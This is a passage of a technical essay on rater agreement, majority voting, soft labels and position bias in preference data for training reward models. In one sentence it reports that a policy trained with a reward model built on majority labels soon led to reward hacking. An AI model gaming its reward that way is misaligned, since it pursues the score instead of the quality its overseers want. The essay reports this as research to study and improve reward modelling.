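To reach an alpha of 0.8, raters must pick the better response about 95% of the time, and to reach 0.667, about 91%. Raters with identical preferences who give their usual answer only 80% of the time can reach at most 0.36. Alpha also depends on which pairs are compared. A developer can reach either value by pairing excellent responses with terrible ones, but those labels are of little use for training a reward model. I would therefore consider an alpha of 0.4 unremarkable on close pairs, but on pairs with an obvious winner I would take it as a sign of a problem with the raters or the instructions.

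Differences in taste lower alpha further. Kraus and Kroll argue that disagreement is noise when a task has a single observable answer, such as how often a name appears in a document, but carries information when raters must draw on their own beliefs and experience. Many preference tasks involve both. In *Diverging Preferences*, Zhang, Wang and colleagues (2024) examined pairs from two public datasets where raters had chosen opposite winners, and sorted the disagreements into ten overlapping causes. Differences in length contributed to 38% of the disagreements in one dataset and 44% in the other, while factual and other errors contributed to 14% and 24%. They conclude that most disagreements reflect individual taste.

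The conclusion is plausible, but it rests on the researchers' interpretation of why people disagreed. A careless click on the shorter of two responses could easily look like a preference for brevity. When three of the researchers independently sorted the same disagreements, their alphas were 0.68 and 0.62, so agreement was just above Krippendorff's lower threshold for one set of classifications and below it for the other.

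### Agreement in well-known preference datasets

Published agreement figures for preference data vary widely, and much of the variation comes from studies using different measures. The table shows results before any filtering for agreement.

| Dataset | What the raters' labels recorded | Measure | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| InstructGPT, raters who produced the training labels | Preferred response | Percentage agreement | 72.6% |
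| InstructGPT, separate raters | Preferred response | Percentage agreement | 77.3% |
| Anthropic's HH, 720 pairs relabelled by students | A, B or no preference | Percentage agreement | 59% |
| The same 720 pairs | A, B or no preference | Weighted kappa | 0.40 |
| The same 720 pairs | Winner and strength | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.43 |
| MultiPref | Winner and strength, ties allowed | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.268 |
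| HelpSteer2 | Difference between two helpfulness scores | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.389 |
| HelpSteer2-Preference | Winner and strength, no ties | Quadratic weighted kappa | 0.489 |

The InstructGPT percentages are far higher than the kappas beneath them, but they aren't corrected for chance agreement. If there were no ties and each side won half the time, 72.6% would correspond to a coefficient of about 0.45, and 77.3% to about 0.55. OpenAI screened the raters who produced the training labels and answered their questions in a shared chat room. The separate raters took no screening test but agreed more often, so more preparation doesn't always mean more agreement.

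The HH rows all describe one set of labels, collected for *Sources of Disagreement in Data for LLM Instruction Tuning* (Dsouza and Kovatchev, 2025). Thirty-three computer science students relabelled a sample of Anthropic's HH dataset, which contains pairs of responses labelled for helpfulness and harmlessness. Two students judged each pair, with deliberately vague instructions about what "quality" meant. They gave the same answer 59% of the time. When the researchers also counted a match whenever either student had no preference, agreement rose by 22 points to 81%. For labels of which response was better and by how much, weighted kappa was 0.43 and alpha was 0.44, so the choice between the two measures made almost no difference here. These figures describe the students, and Anthropic's original raters may have agreed more or less.

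MultiPref has the lowest coefficient, 0.268, which Zhang and colleagues calculated. *ResponseRank* (2025) reports that each pair went to two crowd workers and two people with a graduate degree in the relevant subject, and that about 26% of the votes were ties after very long texts were removed. These details may help to explain the low coefficient. Experts may value different things from crowd workers, so the coefficient doesn't show how well the members of either group agree with each other.

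The two HelpSteer2 figures come from the same project, in which raters first scored each response's helpfulness from 1 to 5, then compared the two responses directly. Zhang and colleagues got 0.389 by subtracting one score from the other, while Wang and colleagues got 0.489 from the direct comparisons. Subtraction combines the errors in two scores and hides small preferences. When Wang and colleagues combined the direct comparisons, 45.5% of pairs with equal helpfulness scores still had a winner.

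The evidence is mixed on whether people agree more when they compare responses than when they score them one at a time. Dsouza and Kovatchev had the same students do both tasks and found similar agreement, with a weighted kappa of 0.48 for scores and 0.43 for comparisons. *Preferences Order, Ratings Anchor* (2026), which collected experts' judgements of aesthetic quality, found higher agreement for comparisons. Each expert's ranking correlated with the group's consensus at 0.78 to 0.92 for comparisons and 0.71 to 0.87 for scores. One reason is that people use scales differently. Some experts gave the highest or lowest score 10% of the time, and others up to 81%. The correlations with the consensus can't be compared with the coefficients in the table, because averaging removes much of the noise from a consensus, so a rater will usually match it better than they match another individual.

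### How filtering raised kappa from 0.489 to 0.878

For HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues emphasise the agreement measured after filtering rather than the initial weighted kappa of 0.489. Removing outlying votes, and pairs whose three remaining votes were more than two points apart, raised kappa to 0.843. Removing pairs that averaged zero then raised it to 0.878. The researchers describe both values as strong and take the increase as a sign that removing outlying votes works well.

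Removing votes that disagree raises measured agreement, whatever the quality of the labels. If three people choose between the two items in each pair by tossing coins, at least two of them will always match. A researcher who keeps only two matching votes per pair will therefore find perfect agreement, even though the votes are random.

The rules for HelpSteer2-Preference are less extreme, but I calculated their effect on votes from three raters who choose among the six grades at random. All three raters favor the same response a quarter of the time. The filters keep all of these pairs, because votes of 1, 2 and 3 are never more than two points apart. The only other pairs that pass the first filter have a mixture of −1 and 1 votes, and the second filter removes them.

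| Stage | Weighted kappa, real raters | Pairs left | Weighted agreement, random clicking | Pairs left |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| All votes | 0.489 | 100% | 0 | 100% |
| After removing outlying votes and widely split pairs | 0.843 | 90% | 0.83 | 28% |
| After also removing pairs that average zero | 0.878 | about 70% | 0.86 | 25% |

Random clicking produces a final kappa of 0.86, very close to the real raters' 0.878, so the final kappa is very little evidence of whether the raters were any good. Wang and colleagues' raters clearly weren't clicking at random, though, because their agreement was 0.489 before filtering and 90% of their pairs survived the first filter, compared with 28% for random clicking. The random figures use squared differences between the grades, and other ways of weighting would change them somewhat. Some of the real pairs also had four or five votes, which makes it easier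 to find three that are close together.

Removing an outlying vote can still be sensible, since the vote may be a mistake. But the 0.878 figure measures only how closely the remaining votes agree, and 0.489 is the better guide to how much new raters would agree on new pairs.

Dsouza and Kovatchev's student raters show the same effect. Discarding the 13% of pairs on which the students disagreed most raised the weighted kappa from 0.43 to 0.72, which the researchers took to mean that the remaining data were of high quality. Their own results count against the idea that the filter removes pairs that are ambiguous for everybody, because only about a quarter of the pairs with wide disagreement in one task also had it in the other, even though the same students judged the same responses. The rise in kappa also doesn't measure what a reward model loses when developers discard contested pairs.

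### Raters can agree and still be wrong

Agreement between raters is evidence of replicability, meaning that other raters would give similar labels. It does not establish accuracy, which Krippendorff defines as agreement with a trusted standard. He considers evidence of accuracy stronger than evidence of replicability, but such standards are rarely available.

One team of raters can agree with each other more often than another team does and still be right less often. For example, two teams might compare answers to factual questions where the more confident response is right half of the time. Raters in the first team choose the confident response in 90% of pairs, whether or not it is right. Raters in the second team check facts and choose the right response in 80% of pairs, and their mistakes are independent.

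| | Two raters agree | Alpha | Labels that are right |
|---|---|---|---|
| Team that follows confidence | 82% | 0.64 | 50% |
| Team that checks facts | 68% | 0.36 | 80% |

A developer who hired the team with the higher alpha would get labels that contain no information about truth. The example is invented, but the experiments on confident wording and persuasive errors suggest that raters do share such tendencies. Alpha can also be inflated if raters see the answers in the same order and all favour the same position. A shared origin can have the same effect. Dsouza and Kovatchev found that language models agreed with one another more than the students did, and suggest that this may reflect bias and a lack of diversity among the models.

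The way a project manages its raters can also produce agreement. Krippendorff warns against choosing raters who know each other well, giving them thorough but undocumented training, letting them discuss how to interpret the instructions, and settling doubts by consensus. All of these raise agreement without showing that anyone else could reproduce the labels from the written instructions. Very detailed rules can also lead raters to agree on groupings that few other people would make. Kraus and Kroll retell the story of a project at UCLA that sorted television programmes by how violent they were. The researchers concentrated on getting high agreement, and ended up with *America's Funniest Home Videos* in the same category as the crime drama *Walker, Texas Ranger*.

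Reidsma and Carletta tested how shared errors affect a model trained on the labels. They simulated 3,000 items whose true labels they knew, corrupted the labels to imitate human mistakes, and trained a neural network on 2,000 of them. When the mistakes were random, they had little effect on what the network learned. It scored better against the true labels than against the corrupted ones, because it was sometimes right when the simulated rater was wrong. When the simulated raters overused one label, the network learned to overuse it too, and it looked more accurate than it was because the test labels contained the same error. This could happen even with a kappa above 0.8 if the features the network learned from were only weakly related to the true labels.

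One suggested test looks at only the items on which two raters disagree and checks whether one rater's label predicts the other's. If it does, the disagreements contain a pattern that a machine could learn. The test needs at least three possible labels, because when raters can choose only A or B, every disagreement consists of one A and one B, and each label always predicts the other. For pairwise comparisons, a researcher could instead check whether the same rater tends to choose the longer response, or the one on the left, when the two disagree.

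Neither check can detect a bias that all the raters share, because such a bias produces no disagreements. To detect one, researchers need pairs with known answers, or pairs in which they have changed only one feature, such as the confidence of the wording.

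## What is lost when several votes become one majority label?

When several raters judge the same pair of responses, developers usually train on a single label, the one most raters chose. A 2–1 vote for A and a 3–0 vote for A both become "A is better". Merging the votes corrects some mistakes, but it also discards how close the vote was, which a Bradley-Terry reward model needs in order to learn how large the margin between the responses should be.

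### The case for voting

In 1785 the French mathematician Nicolas de Condorcet showed that a majority can be right more often than the people in it. If each of three raters picks the better response with probability $p$, and they make their mistakes independently, the majority picks it with probability

$$p^3 + 3p^2(1-p)$$

If three raters each independently choose the right label with probability $p = 0.7$, all three are right 34.3% of the time and exactly two are right 44.1% of the time, so the majority label is right 78.4% of the time. Five raters would raise this to 83.7%. But when $p$ is below one half, the majority is right less often than a single rater. If a wrong answer is convincing enough to lower $p$ to 0.4, a majority of three is right only 35.2% of the time.

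*Jury theorems* explains that such theorems usually assume voters are competent and independent. Raters who rely on the same misleading cue are not independent. If three raters are each right 70% of the time and always make the same mistakes, their majority is also right 70% of the time.

Partly shared mistakes have a milder effect. Suppose each rater is right 85% of the time on four-fifths of the pairs. On the other fifth, the wrong response sounds so confident that each rater is right only 10% of the time. Overall, one rater is then right 70% of the time and a majority of three 75.7%. Even a huge panel would not get past 80%, because it would almost always choose the wrong response on the pairs where that response sounds confident. Dietrich and Spiekermann (2012) proved a similar general result, that under premises more realistic than full independence, large crowds are fallible but still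 better than small groups.

The theorem also assumes that there is a right answer. If two raters want a short explanation and the third wants a long one, the third hasn't made a mistake that a majority vote could correct.

### How voting stretches the margins

Suppose the true margin between two responses is 1, so 73% of raters choose the better one. A reward model trained on individual votes learns a margin of 1. A majority of three raters picks the better response 82% of the time, so a reward model trained only on majority labels learns a margin of $\log(0.822/0.178)$, or 1.53.

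| True margin | One rater picks the better response | Majority of three picks it | Margin learned from three | Margin learned from five |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 62% | 68% | 0.75 | 0.95 |
| 1 | 73% | 82% | 1.53 | 1.95 |
| 2 | 88% | 96% | 3.20 | 4.25 |

A reward model trained on majority labels is overconfident about how people will choose, though it still ranks the responses correctly. If voting stretched every reward margin by the same factor, a developer could compensate by raising $\beta$, the weight on the RLHF penalty for moving away from the starting model, by that factor. But the factor depends on the number of votes, which can vary from pair to pair and is missing from many published datasets.

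*How many labelers do you have?* (Cheng, Asi and Duchi, 2022) analyses a simplified version of this problem, in which all raters apply the same rule with some randomness. When each item gets $m$ votes, the scores learned from majority labels grow roughly in proportion to $\sqrt{m}$, while those learned from all the votes keep the correct scale. Quadrupling the number of raters per item cuts the variance in the estimated rule to a quarter if the model learns from every vote, but only to about half if it learns from majority labels. With larger panels, the majority label becomes almost certain for all but the closest items, so fewer labels carry information about the size of a margin.

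Their results also support majority voting when the assumed formula for how raters choose is wrong. In that case, a model trained on every individual vote eventually stops improving as each item gets more votes, while a model trained on majority labels keeps improving slowly. A developer who doubts that raters follow the Bradley-Terry formula may therefore have reason to merge votes.

Testing against majority labels can conceal the overconfidence. *Metric-Dependent Annotation Saturation for Learning from Label Distributions* (2026) describes a model that assigns 62% probability to an answer that 62% of people chose. Standard calibration tests compare this figure with the majority label, so the model appears underconfident. A reward model that correctly predicts that individual raters pick the better response 73% of the time would also appear underconfident on a test set where majorities of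 three pick it 82% of the time.

### What happens to minority views

Suppose the 73–27 split arises because 73% of raters prefer short answers and 27% prefer long ones. If a project draws three raters at random for each pair and records the majority vote, 18% of the labels will favor the long answer. With five raters the figure falls to 12%, and if every rater voted on every pair it would be zero.

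Majority voting can reverse what a reward model learns about a feature, because a narrow majority produces the same label as a unanimous one. Suppose 75% of raters prefer the longer response in three-fifths of the pairs, but only 10% prefer it in the rest. Longer responses get 49% of all votes, but they win 52% of the labels when three raters vote on each pair. A reward model that couldn't tell the two kinds of pair apart would learn to favour longer responses if trained on the majority labels, but shorter ones if trained on the individual votes.

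### How reward models treat contested pairs

Zhang and colleagues counted a pair of responses as contested if raters chose opposite winners and at least one rater had more than a slight preference. By this definition, 39% of the pairs in MultiPref and 24% of those in HelpSteer2 were contested. They found disagreements over length, and many where the request could be read in two ways. In response to "Pretend you are a postgresql server", one model described the virtues of a database and the other displayed a command prompt. Refusals also divided raters. When a user asked about acceptable ways to physically discipline a pet, one response declined on principle and the other gave a list.

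The researchers then checked whether reward models were less decisive about contested pairs. For one model, trained to predict merged helpfulness scores in HelpSteer2, the average gap between the two responses was:

| How the raters had voted | Average gap in predicted scores |
|---|---|
| Agreed on a winner | 1.57 |
| Contested | 1.22 |
| Contested, with strong preferences on both sides | 1.34 |
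| Agreed on a tie | 0.86 |

The gap for contested pairs was about halfway between the gaps for agreed winners and agreed ties. When raters strongly preferred opposite responses, it was closer to the gap for agreed winners, even though these were the most divisive pairs. Training on every vote made the reward models less confident in general, but didn't help them distinguish contested pairs from the rest. On MultiPref, the predicted chance that raters would choose the higher-scoring response fell from 79% to 67% for pairs with an agreed winner, and from 66% to 58% for agreed ties.

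Some of this failure is unavoidable, because a few votes are a poor guide to whether a pair is divisive. If every rater has the same tastes and picks the better response 73% of the time, four raters will be unanimous on only 29% of pairs. The other 71% will have at least one dissenting vote, and a model could not predict which pairs those would be from the text of the responses.

The LLM judge that Zhang and colleagues tested on MultiPref named a winner about as often when people disagreed (73.8% of pairs) as when they agreed on a winner (73.1%).

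### When experts and crowd workers vote separately

A majority label also depends on who was asked. *Whose Gold?* (Jha, 2026) compares crowd workers with experts in MultiPref, where two of each voted on every pair. On 2,885 of the 10,461 pairs, the two crowd workers agreed with each other and so did the two experts. The groups gave different labels to 23.6% of these pairs. They chose opposite winners on 9.2%, and in the other disagreements one group called a tie. In MT-Bench, a smaller dataset, the benchmark's creators and recruited experts gave different labels to 30.5% of 246 items that both had judged, and chose opposite winners on 8.5%.

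The 9.2% could arise even if experts and crowd workers want the same things. Leaving ties aside, if all four raters had identical tastes and each picked the better response 82% of the time, two groups of two would still give opposite answers on about 9% of the pairs where each group was unanimous. Shuffling the four raters between the groups and repeating the count would show how much of the disagreement is due to chance.

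In Jha's tests, all three LLM judges agreed with the crowd's majority more often than with the experts' majority, by about 4 to 7 percentage points. The gap could reflect a difference in taste or just noisier labels from the experts, who disagreed with each other on half of the pairs. Either way, how often a judge "agrees with humans" depends partly on which humans the developer hired.

With two raters per group, a project needs a rule for split votes, and the choice of rule affects the result far more than one might expect. Jha tried five approaches:

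| Treatment of split votes in MultiPref | Labels that differ between groups | Opposite winners | Models that change rank |
|---|---|---|---|
| Use only pairs where both groups are unanimous | 23.6% | 9.2% | 0 of 6 |
| Count every split as a tie | 41.2% | 2.5% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then B, then a tie | 44.9% | 29.8% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer B, then a tie, then A | 36.6% | 9.4% | 0 of 6 |
| Prefer A, then a tie, then B | 49.8% | 16.8% | 4 of 6 |

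The share of opposite winners can therefore range from 2.5% to 29.8% for the same votes. Rules that favour a slot are particularly risky in this dataset because B gets 1.78 times as many votes as A. Jha attributes the changed ranking in the last row to this imbalance rather than to a real difference between the groups.

In the other four rows, experts and crowd workers ranked the six models identically. Many disagreements over individual pairs cancel out when a ranking averages thousands of pairs. The rankings also matched because there were only six models and one of the gaps between them was large. Replacing crowd votes with expert votes changed each model's win rate by up to 2.8 points, and the difference between two models' changes had a standard deviation of 2.6 points. With changes that size, two models 0.8 points apart, as one neighbouring pair was, have a 38% chance of swapping places.

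Larger leaderboards pack models more closely together. Jha calculated the chance that at least one model would change rank if the models were evenly spaced over the same range of win rates:

| Models on the leaderboard | Gap between neighbours | Chance that at least one changes rank |
|---|---|---|
| 6 | 4.0 points | 28% |
| 10 | 2.2 points | 86% |
| 20 | 1.1 points | 99.97% |

Jha supports these estimates by noting that resampling the real data for six models also gives 28%. This match is weaker support than it seems, because the real models are not evenly spaced. With their actual gaps (11.1, 2.9, 2.8, 0.8 and 2.5 points), the same calculation gives a chance of more than 60%. The broad conclusion doesn't depend on the exact figure, since a leaderboard with 20 models in that range will have many neighbours close enough to swap. Often a swap would move a model by only one place. A reward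 model is more vulnerable, because it learns from the individual labels.

### Ties and forced choices

A vote can also misrepresent the rater who cast it. Suppose a project doesn't allow ties, and 60 of 100 raters choose A. The same votes could come from 60 raters who think A is better and 40 who think B is, or from 20 who think A is better and 80 who find the two equally good and split evenly because they have to choose one.

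Guerdan, Barocas and colleagues (2025), in *Validating LLM-as-a-Judge Systems under Rating Indeterminacy*, proved that no analysis can recover the difference from forced choices alone. They propose giving every combination of acceptable answers its own option. A pairwise comparison would add a tie, and a yes-or-no task would add a "maybe" that raters are told to use when both answers are reasonable. If that isn't practical, a project can ask raters to select every answer they consider reasonable.

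The researchers tested eight language models as judges on 11 rating tasks, such as deciding whether a comment is toxic. When they compared the judges with people's forced choices about toxicity, Claude 3.5 Sonnet ranked first and Mistral Small seventh. When they allowed for people who would have accepted both answers, Mistral Small ranked first, and Claude's decisions to allow or block a comment were 30% less consistent with people's. However, the human data contained only forced choices, so the researchers had to assume how often people would have accepted a second answer. Their results show how wrong a forced-choice evaluation could be, but the size of the error in a real project depends on how often people would accept both answers, which few have checked. None of the 11 tasks compared two chatbot responses.

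Allowing ties also has a drawback, because raters may choose a tie to avoid looking closely, a concern raised in HelpSteer2-Preference. A tie option is most useful when the instructions distinguish "equally good" from "I can't tell".

### Keeping every vote

The simplest alternative to a majority label is to train on the share of votes. If $q$ is the share of raters who chose A and $\Delta$ is the margin in favour of A, the loss becomes

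$$\mathcal{L} = -\big[\,q \log \sigma(\Delta) + (1-q)\log(1-\sigma(\Delta))\,\big]$$

A soft label records the share of votes each response received. For a pair with two votes for A and one for B, the loss equals the average of the losses for the three separate votes, and it is lowest when the model predicts a 67% chance that a rater prefers A. Treating each vote as its own training example has the same effect, except that pairs with more votes count for more.

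Three votes give only a rough estimate of how people in general would split. Lin, Lu and colleagues (2025), in *Data with High and Consistent Preference Difference Are Better for Reward Model*, calculated that when the true share is between 30% and 70%, estimating it to within ten percentage points takes 28 to 97 votes per pair, depending on how certain the developer wants to be. But the errors in soft labels, which record the share of votes for each response, average out across similar pairs. If 73% of people would choose the better response in each pair, its vote share averages 73% regardless of the number of raters, whereas the majority of three raters chooses it 82% of the time.

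Gheibi and Ghazizadeh (2026), in *Same Target, Different Basins*, compared two ways of using every vote in image classification. One trains on the soft label. The other trains on a single rater's vote for each image and changes the vote on each pass through the data. The methods did equally well when each image had many votes, but using single votes worked better when there were few. This advantage may not carry over to preference labels, but it would be easy to test.

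In *Variance-aware Reward Modeling with Anchor Guidance*, Fang, Han and colleagues (2026) trained Bradley-Terry reward models on soft labels and on majority labels from the same datasets, then tested them on two benchmarks. The Brier score is the average squared difference between the predicted probability and the recorded choice, so lower is better.

| Training data | Benchmark | Accuracy, soft labels | Accuracy, majority labels | Brier score, soft labels | Brier score, majority labels |
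|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MultiPref | RewardBench | 71.7% | 75.9% | 0.209 | 0.194 |
| MultiPref | PPE-P | 59.3% | 57.1% | 0.236 | 0.295 |
| HelpSteer3 | RewardBench | 79.4% | 77.7% | 0.169 | 0.178 |
| HelpSteer3 | PPE-P | 60.9% | 60.3% | 0.267 | 0.285 |

Soft labels did better in three of the four rows. As expected, the models trained on them also predicted smaller margins. When Fang and colleagues used the MultiPref reward models for reinforcement learning, the one trained on majority labels soon led to reward hacking, while the one trained on soft labels held up better. However, they measured response quality with another reward model, not human raters.

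### Weighting raters by their accuracy

Soft labels count every vote equally, including those of careless raters. A method that Dawid and Skene developed for clinical records estimates how accurate each rater is and weights their votes accordingly. In its simplest form for two options, rater $j$ has accuracy $a_j$ and a vote worth

$$w_j = \log\frac{a_j}{1-a_j}$$

If A and B were equally likely to be better before anyone voted, the log-odds that A is better are the total weight of the raters who chose A minus the total weight of those who chose B. A rater with 90% accuracy has a weight of 2.20, and one with 60% accuracy has a weight of 0.41. If one rater with 90% accuracy chooses A and two raters with 60% accuracy choose B, the log-odds are 1.39, which means A has an 80% chance of being better, but a majority vote would record B.

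Nobody knows the raters' accuracies in advance, so the algorithm starts with provisional labels, such as the majority's. It estimates each rater's accuracy against those labels, recalculates the labels using the estimates to weight the votes, and repeats both steps until the results stabilize. The full version estimates each rater's error rates separately for each true label, which allows for a rater who overuses one option. In tests on images with artificially corrupted labels, *To Aggregate or Not?* (2022) found that this kind of algorithm often left fewer wrong labels than majority voting but took much longer to run.

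Describing raters by their "accuracy" assumes, as Condorcet's theorem does, that each pair has one right answer. A rater who consistently prefers long answers in a project where most people prefer short ones will look inaccurate. If the rater disagrees with the consensus more than half the time, $a_j$ falls below 0.5 and $w_j$ becomes negative, so the algorithm treats their vote for a long answer as evidence that the short one is better. The method is therefore suitable for finding factual errors, but it may be worse than a plain majority for questions of taste. *AI of the People, by the People, for the People* (2026), a survey of collective control over AI, likewise describes soft labels as especially appropriate where disagreement can be legitimate.

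### Reward models that predict a spread of opinion

Even with soft labels, a Bradley-Terry model gives each response a single score. If half of the raters love A and hate B while the other half feel the opposite, the margin is zero, just as it is when everyone finds the responses equally good. Some reward models therefore predict a distribution of scores for each response. The most common design uses a normal distribution with mean $\mu$ and standard deviation $s$, and predicts that a rater prefers A with probability

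$$P(A \succ B) = \Phi\left(\frac{\mu_A - \mu_B}{\sqrt{s_A^2 + s_B^2}}\right)$$

where $\Phi$ gives the probability that a standard normal variable falls below a given value. A large $s$ means that people differ widely in how much they like the response.

Knowing only which response each rater preferred isn't enough to determine the means and standard deviations. The model predicts that 76% of raters prefer A if the means are 2 for A and 1 for B with standard deviations of 1, but also if they are 4 and 2 with standard deviations of 2. Zhang and colleagues therefore also use the strength of each preference. Their model predicts a tie when the difference between a rater's two scores is under 0.5, a slight preference from 0.5 to 1.5, and a strong one above that. These fixed cut-offs set the scale of the scores. The next table shows the model's predictions for two pairs with the same means (1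 for A and 0 for B) but different spreads, assuming each rater's scores for the two responses are independent.

| Standard deviation of each response's score | A strongly | A slightly | Tie | B slightly | B strongly |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 24% | 52% | 22% | 2% | 0% |
| 1 | 36% | 28% | 22% | 11% | 4% |

The second pair includes strong preferences for B even though A is ahead on average. The actual training method also allows a rater's scores for similar responses to rise and fall together.

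Zhang and colleagues tested how well several reward models predicted raters' choices and how well they identified contested pairs. They measured the second ability as the probability that a model ranks a random contested pair as more divisive than a random pair on which raters agreed, so guessing would score 0.5.

| Reward model | Choices predicted, MultiPref | Contested pairs recognised, MultiPref | Choices predicted, HelpSteer2 | Contested pairs recognised, HelpSteer2 |
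|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bradley-Terry, majority labels | 66.3% | 0.458 | 68.3% | 0.482 |
| Bradley-Terry, every vote | 64.8% | 0.438 | 67.8% | 0.489 |
| Mean and spread, with strength of preference | 66.4% | 0.615 | 68.4% | 0.582 |
| Probability of each score from 1 to 5 | – | – | 65.9% | 0.648 |

Predicting a spread did not lower accuracy in the third row and lowered it by about two points in the fourth. Recognition of contested pairs improved from slightly worse than guessing to modestly better, but a developer would still get many false alarms.

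Fang and colleagues fix the scale differently. They label each response as poor, acceptable or good, which places it relative to two thresholds. Suppose the thresholds are 0 and 1, and the model predicts an 84% chance that a response is at least acceptable and a 50% chance that it is good. The only normal distribution that fits both figures has a mean of 1 and a standard deviation of 1. With these extra labels, accuracy on RewardBench rose from 71.7% to as much as 82.1% for models trained on MultiPref. The labels came from a strong existing reward model or from LLM judges, so part of the gain probably comes from information from those models rather than from a better account of human disagreement. On PPE-P, accuracy fell from 59.3% to 56.3% for the version that scored 82.1% on RewardBench.

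A normal distribution has a single peak, so it can't describe two camps of raters with nobody in between. *Diffusion Reward Models* (2026) describes a model that generates many possible scores for a response instead of assuming their distribution has a particular shape. The model's predicted distributions had several peaks more often when human raters disagreed more, as one would expect if it had learned that opinions come in groups.

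### Should developers drop contested pairs?

Lin and colleagues argue for dropping contested pairs, which takes less work than modelling them. Most pairs in public datasets have only one vote, which is weak evidence of which response people in general prefer when opinion is evenly divided. Lin and colleagues trained an initial reward model, used it to calculate each pair's margin, discarded the pairs with small margins and trained again on the rest. To check that small margins indicate uncertain labels, they had GPT-4 judge 512 pairs 12 times each. GPT-4 agreed with the recorded label less than half the time in the fifth of pairs with the smallest margins, compared with 83% of the time in the fifth with the largest.

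Lin and colleagues report that filtering improved the language models they trained, with GPT-4 as the evaluator. Their other main result, higher "calibrated accuracy", is less persuasive. They calculate it from the reward model's own margins, $\Delta$, as $1/(1+e^{-\Delta})$, so it measures the model's confidence in its choices. Training on clear-cut pairs should raise that figure even if the choices don't improve. The filter also uses the first reward model to identify close pairs, so it can discard pairs that people find easy to judge but the model scores similarly.

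Keeping only the pairs on which all raters agree distorts the margins more than majority voting does. With three raters and a true margin of 1, all three choose the better response 39.1% of the time and the worse one 1.9% of the time. The better response therefore wins 95% of the unanimous pairs, and a reward model trained on them learns a margin of 3. In general, keeping only unanimous pairs multiplies the margin by the number of raters.

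Whether to exclude items that raters disagreed on should depend on why they disagreed. Kraus and Kroll point out that excluding hard items assumes that there is a true label which disagreement has obscured. This is reasonable if raters couldn't work out whether a program runs correctly, although asking a better-qualified rater would let the item be kept. It's much less reasonable for the disagreements over length, format and refusals that Zhang and colleagues found. A reward model trained without those pairs still has to score long answers and refusals during reinforcement learning, and it will extrapolate from pairs that all raters agreed on.

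Dropping contested items is easier to defend in a benchmark that has to produce a winner. Zhang and colleagues used their reward model to find the 50 most divisive prompts in WildBench, a benchmark scored by an LLM judge. In 21 of them, some models complied with a request and others refused, and the judge preferred the compliant response every time. In six others, a model asked the user to clarify an ambiguous request, and the judge preferred another response in five of them. The researchers recommend removing such prompts from tests of general ability, because a developer may have good reasons to want a model that refuses or asks for clarification. But a benchmark without them can't show how a model handles requests on which users disagree.

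## Does the order of the two responses change the choice, and what does randomising it achieve?

When people are split over two responses, a small push can decide the vote. One possible push is the slot: whether a response appears first or second, or on the left or the right. Position bias is a tendency to choose a response because of its slot. The Bradley-Terry model can represent it as a bonus $g$, the slot advantage, which goes to whichever response comes first:

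$$P(\text{rater picks the first response}) = \sigma(m + g)$$

Here $m$ is the margin in favour of the first response, and $\sigma$ is the logistic function. If the responses are equally good and $g$ is 0.5, raters pick the first one 62% of the time. A negative $g$ means raters are biased towards the second position.

### Counting how often each slot wins

In HelpSteer2-Preference, Wang and colleagues found that raters preferred the second response in 41.6% of comparisons and the first in 36.5%. In the rest, the raters' votes averaged out to no preference. With about 9,100 pairs, the gap is too large to be due to chance. If order were the only cause, the second position would have an advantage of log(41.6/36.5), or 0.13. The advantage for a single rater would be smaller, because combining three raters' votes exaggerates any tendency they share.

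Order may not be the cause, though. Wang and colleagues suggest that stronger models may have written more of the second responses. When raters scored each response's helpfulness separately, the second also scored higher in 39.3% of tasks and the first in 33.9%. This could be because the second responses were better or because raters were more impressed by whatever they read last.

Other raw counts have the same weakness, and they don't all favour the same position. The votes in MultiPref lean heavily towards response B. *PRIMEAPE* (Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues, 2026) collected human judgements of 2,205 pairs in seven languages, and A won 58% to 64% of judgements, excluding ties, on every criterion except safety. Only one rater labelled each pair, so we can't tell how many of those votes would have changed if the responses had been swapped. *PerSo* (2026), a test of judgements about persuasion,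 warns against treating its counts of how often people chose each slot as evidence of bias, because the right answer was in the second slot in most of the items they saw.

An even split between the first and second responses doesn't prove that order had no effect either. *Automated Concept Discovery for LLM-as-a-Judge Preference Analysis* (Wedgwood, Yadav and Smith, 2026) reports that humans preferred the second response almost exactly 50% of the time. But the researchers took votes from existing datasets and then randomly assigned the responses to first or second position, so the split would have been about 50% even if every voter had always picked the response on the left.

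### Showing people the same pair in both orders

Swapping the responses keeps a difference in quality from being mistaken for an effect of order, because each response appears in both positions. *PARIKSHA* (Watts, Gumma and colleagues, 2024) compared 30 models across ten Indian languages. Raters worked on smartphones, could call a tie, and recorded a spoken reason for each choice. The researchers repeated 10% of the comparisons, about 1,970, with the responses swapped, and on average more than 90% of the verdicts stayed the same.

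That is much more consistent than the 68% in the three-day repeat test of chatbots with memory, but the two figures aren't directly comparable. Three raters judged each comparison in PARIKSHA, and the researchers took the majority vote. If the 90% refers to majority votes, individual raters could have been only about 76% consistent. Many of the pairs were also easy to judge, since some models wrote fluent answers and others wrote text full of grammatical errors.

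The result looks worse in *Benchmarking Cognitive Biases in Large Language Models as Evaluators* (Koo, Lee and colleagues, 2023). The researchers split 75 crowd workers into groups of three and gave each group 30 pairs of answers to one question. They counted a choice as biased if the worker picked the same slot in both orders. The share of biased choices was 20% for people and 32% for Vicuna, a small language model of the time. Choosing at random gave 24% for the first slot and 25% for the second.

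A rater with no position bias can still pick the first slot in both orders 20% of the time. If the margin between two responses is 1, such a rater picks the better one 73% of the time. They pick the first slot in both orders if they choose the better response when it is shown first and the worse one when that is shown first, which has a probability of 0.73 × 0.27, or 20%. They pick the second slot in both orders equally often. Ordinary inconsistency could therefore account for the whole human figure.

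The useful evidence is the difference between the two slots. Let $F$ be the share of pairs in which a rater picks the first slot both times, and $L$ the share in which they pick the second slot both times. If the two answers are independent, the margin cancels and

$$\frac{F}{L} = e^{2g}$$

Koo and colleagues give only the larger of the two shares for people, which is 20%. If the other share was also 20%, the slot advantage $g$ is zero. If it was 10%, $g$ is 0.35. For GPT-4 they give both shares, 17% for the first slot and 6% for the second, which implies a $g$ of 0.52. GPT-4 therefore clearly favoured the first slot, even though its larger share was below the human one.

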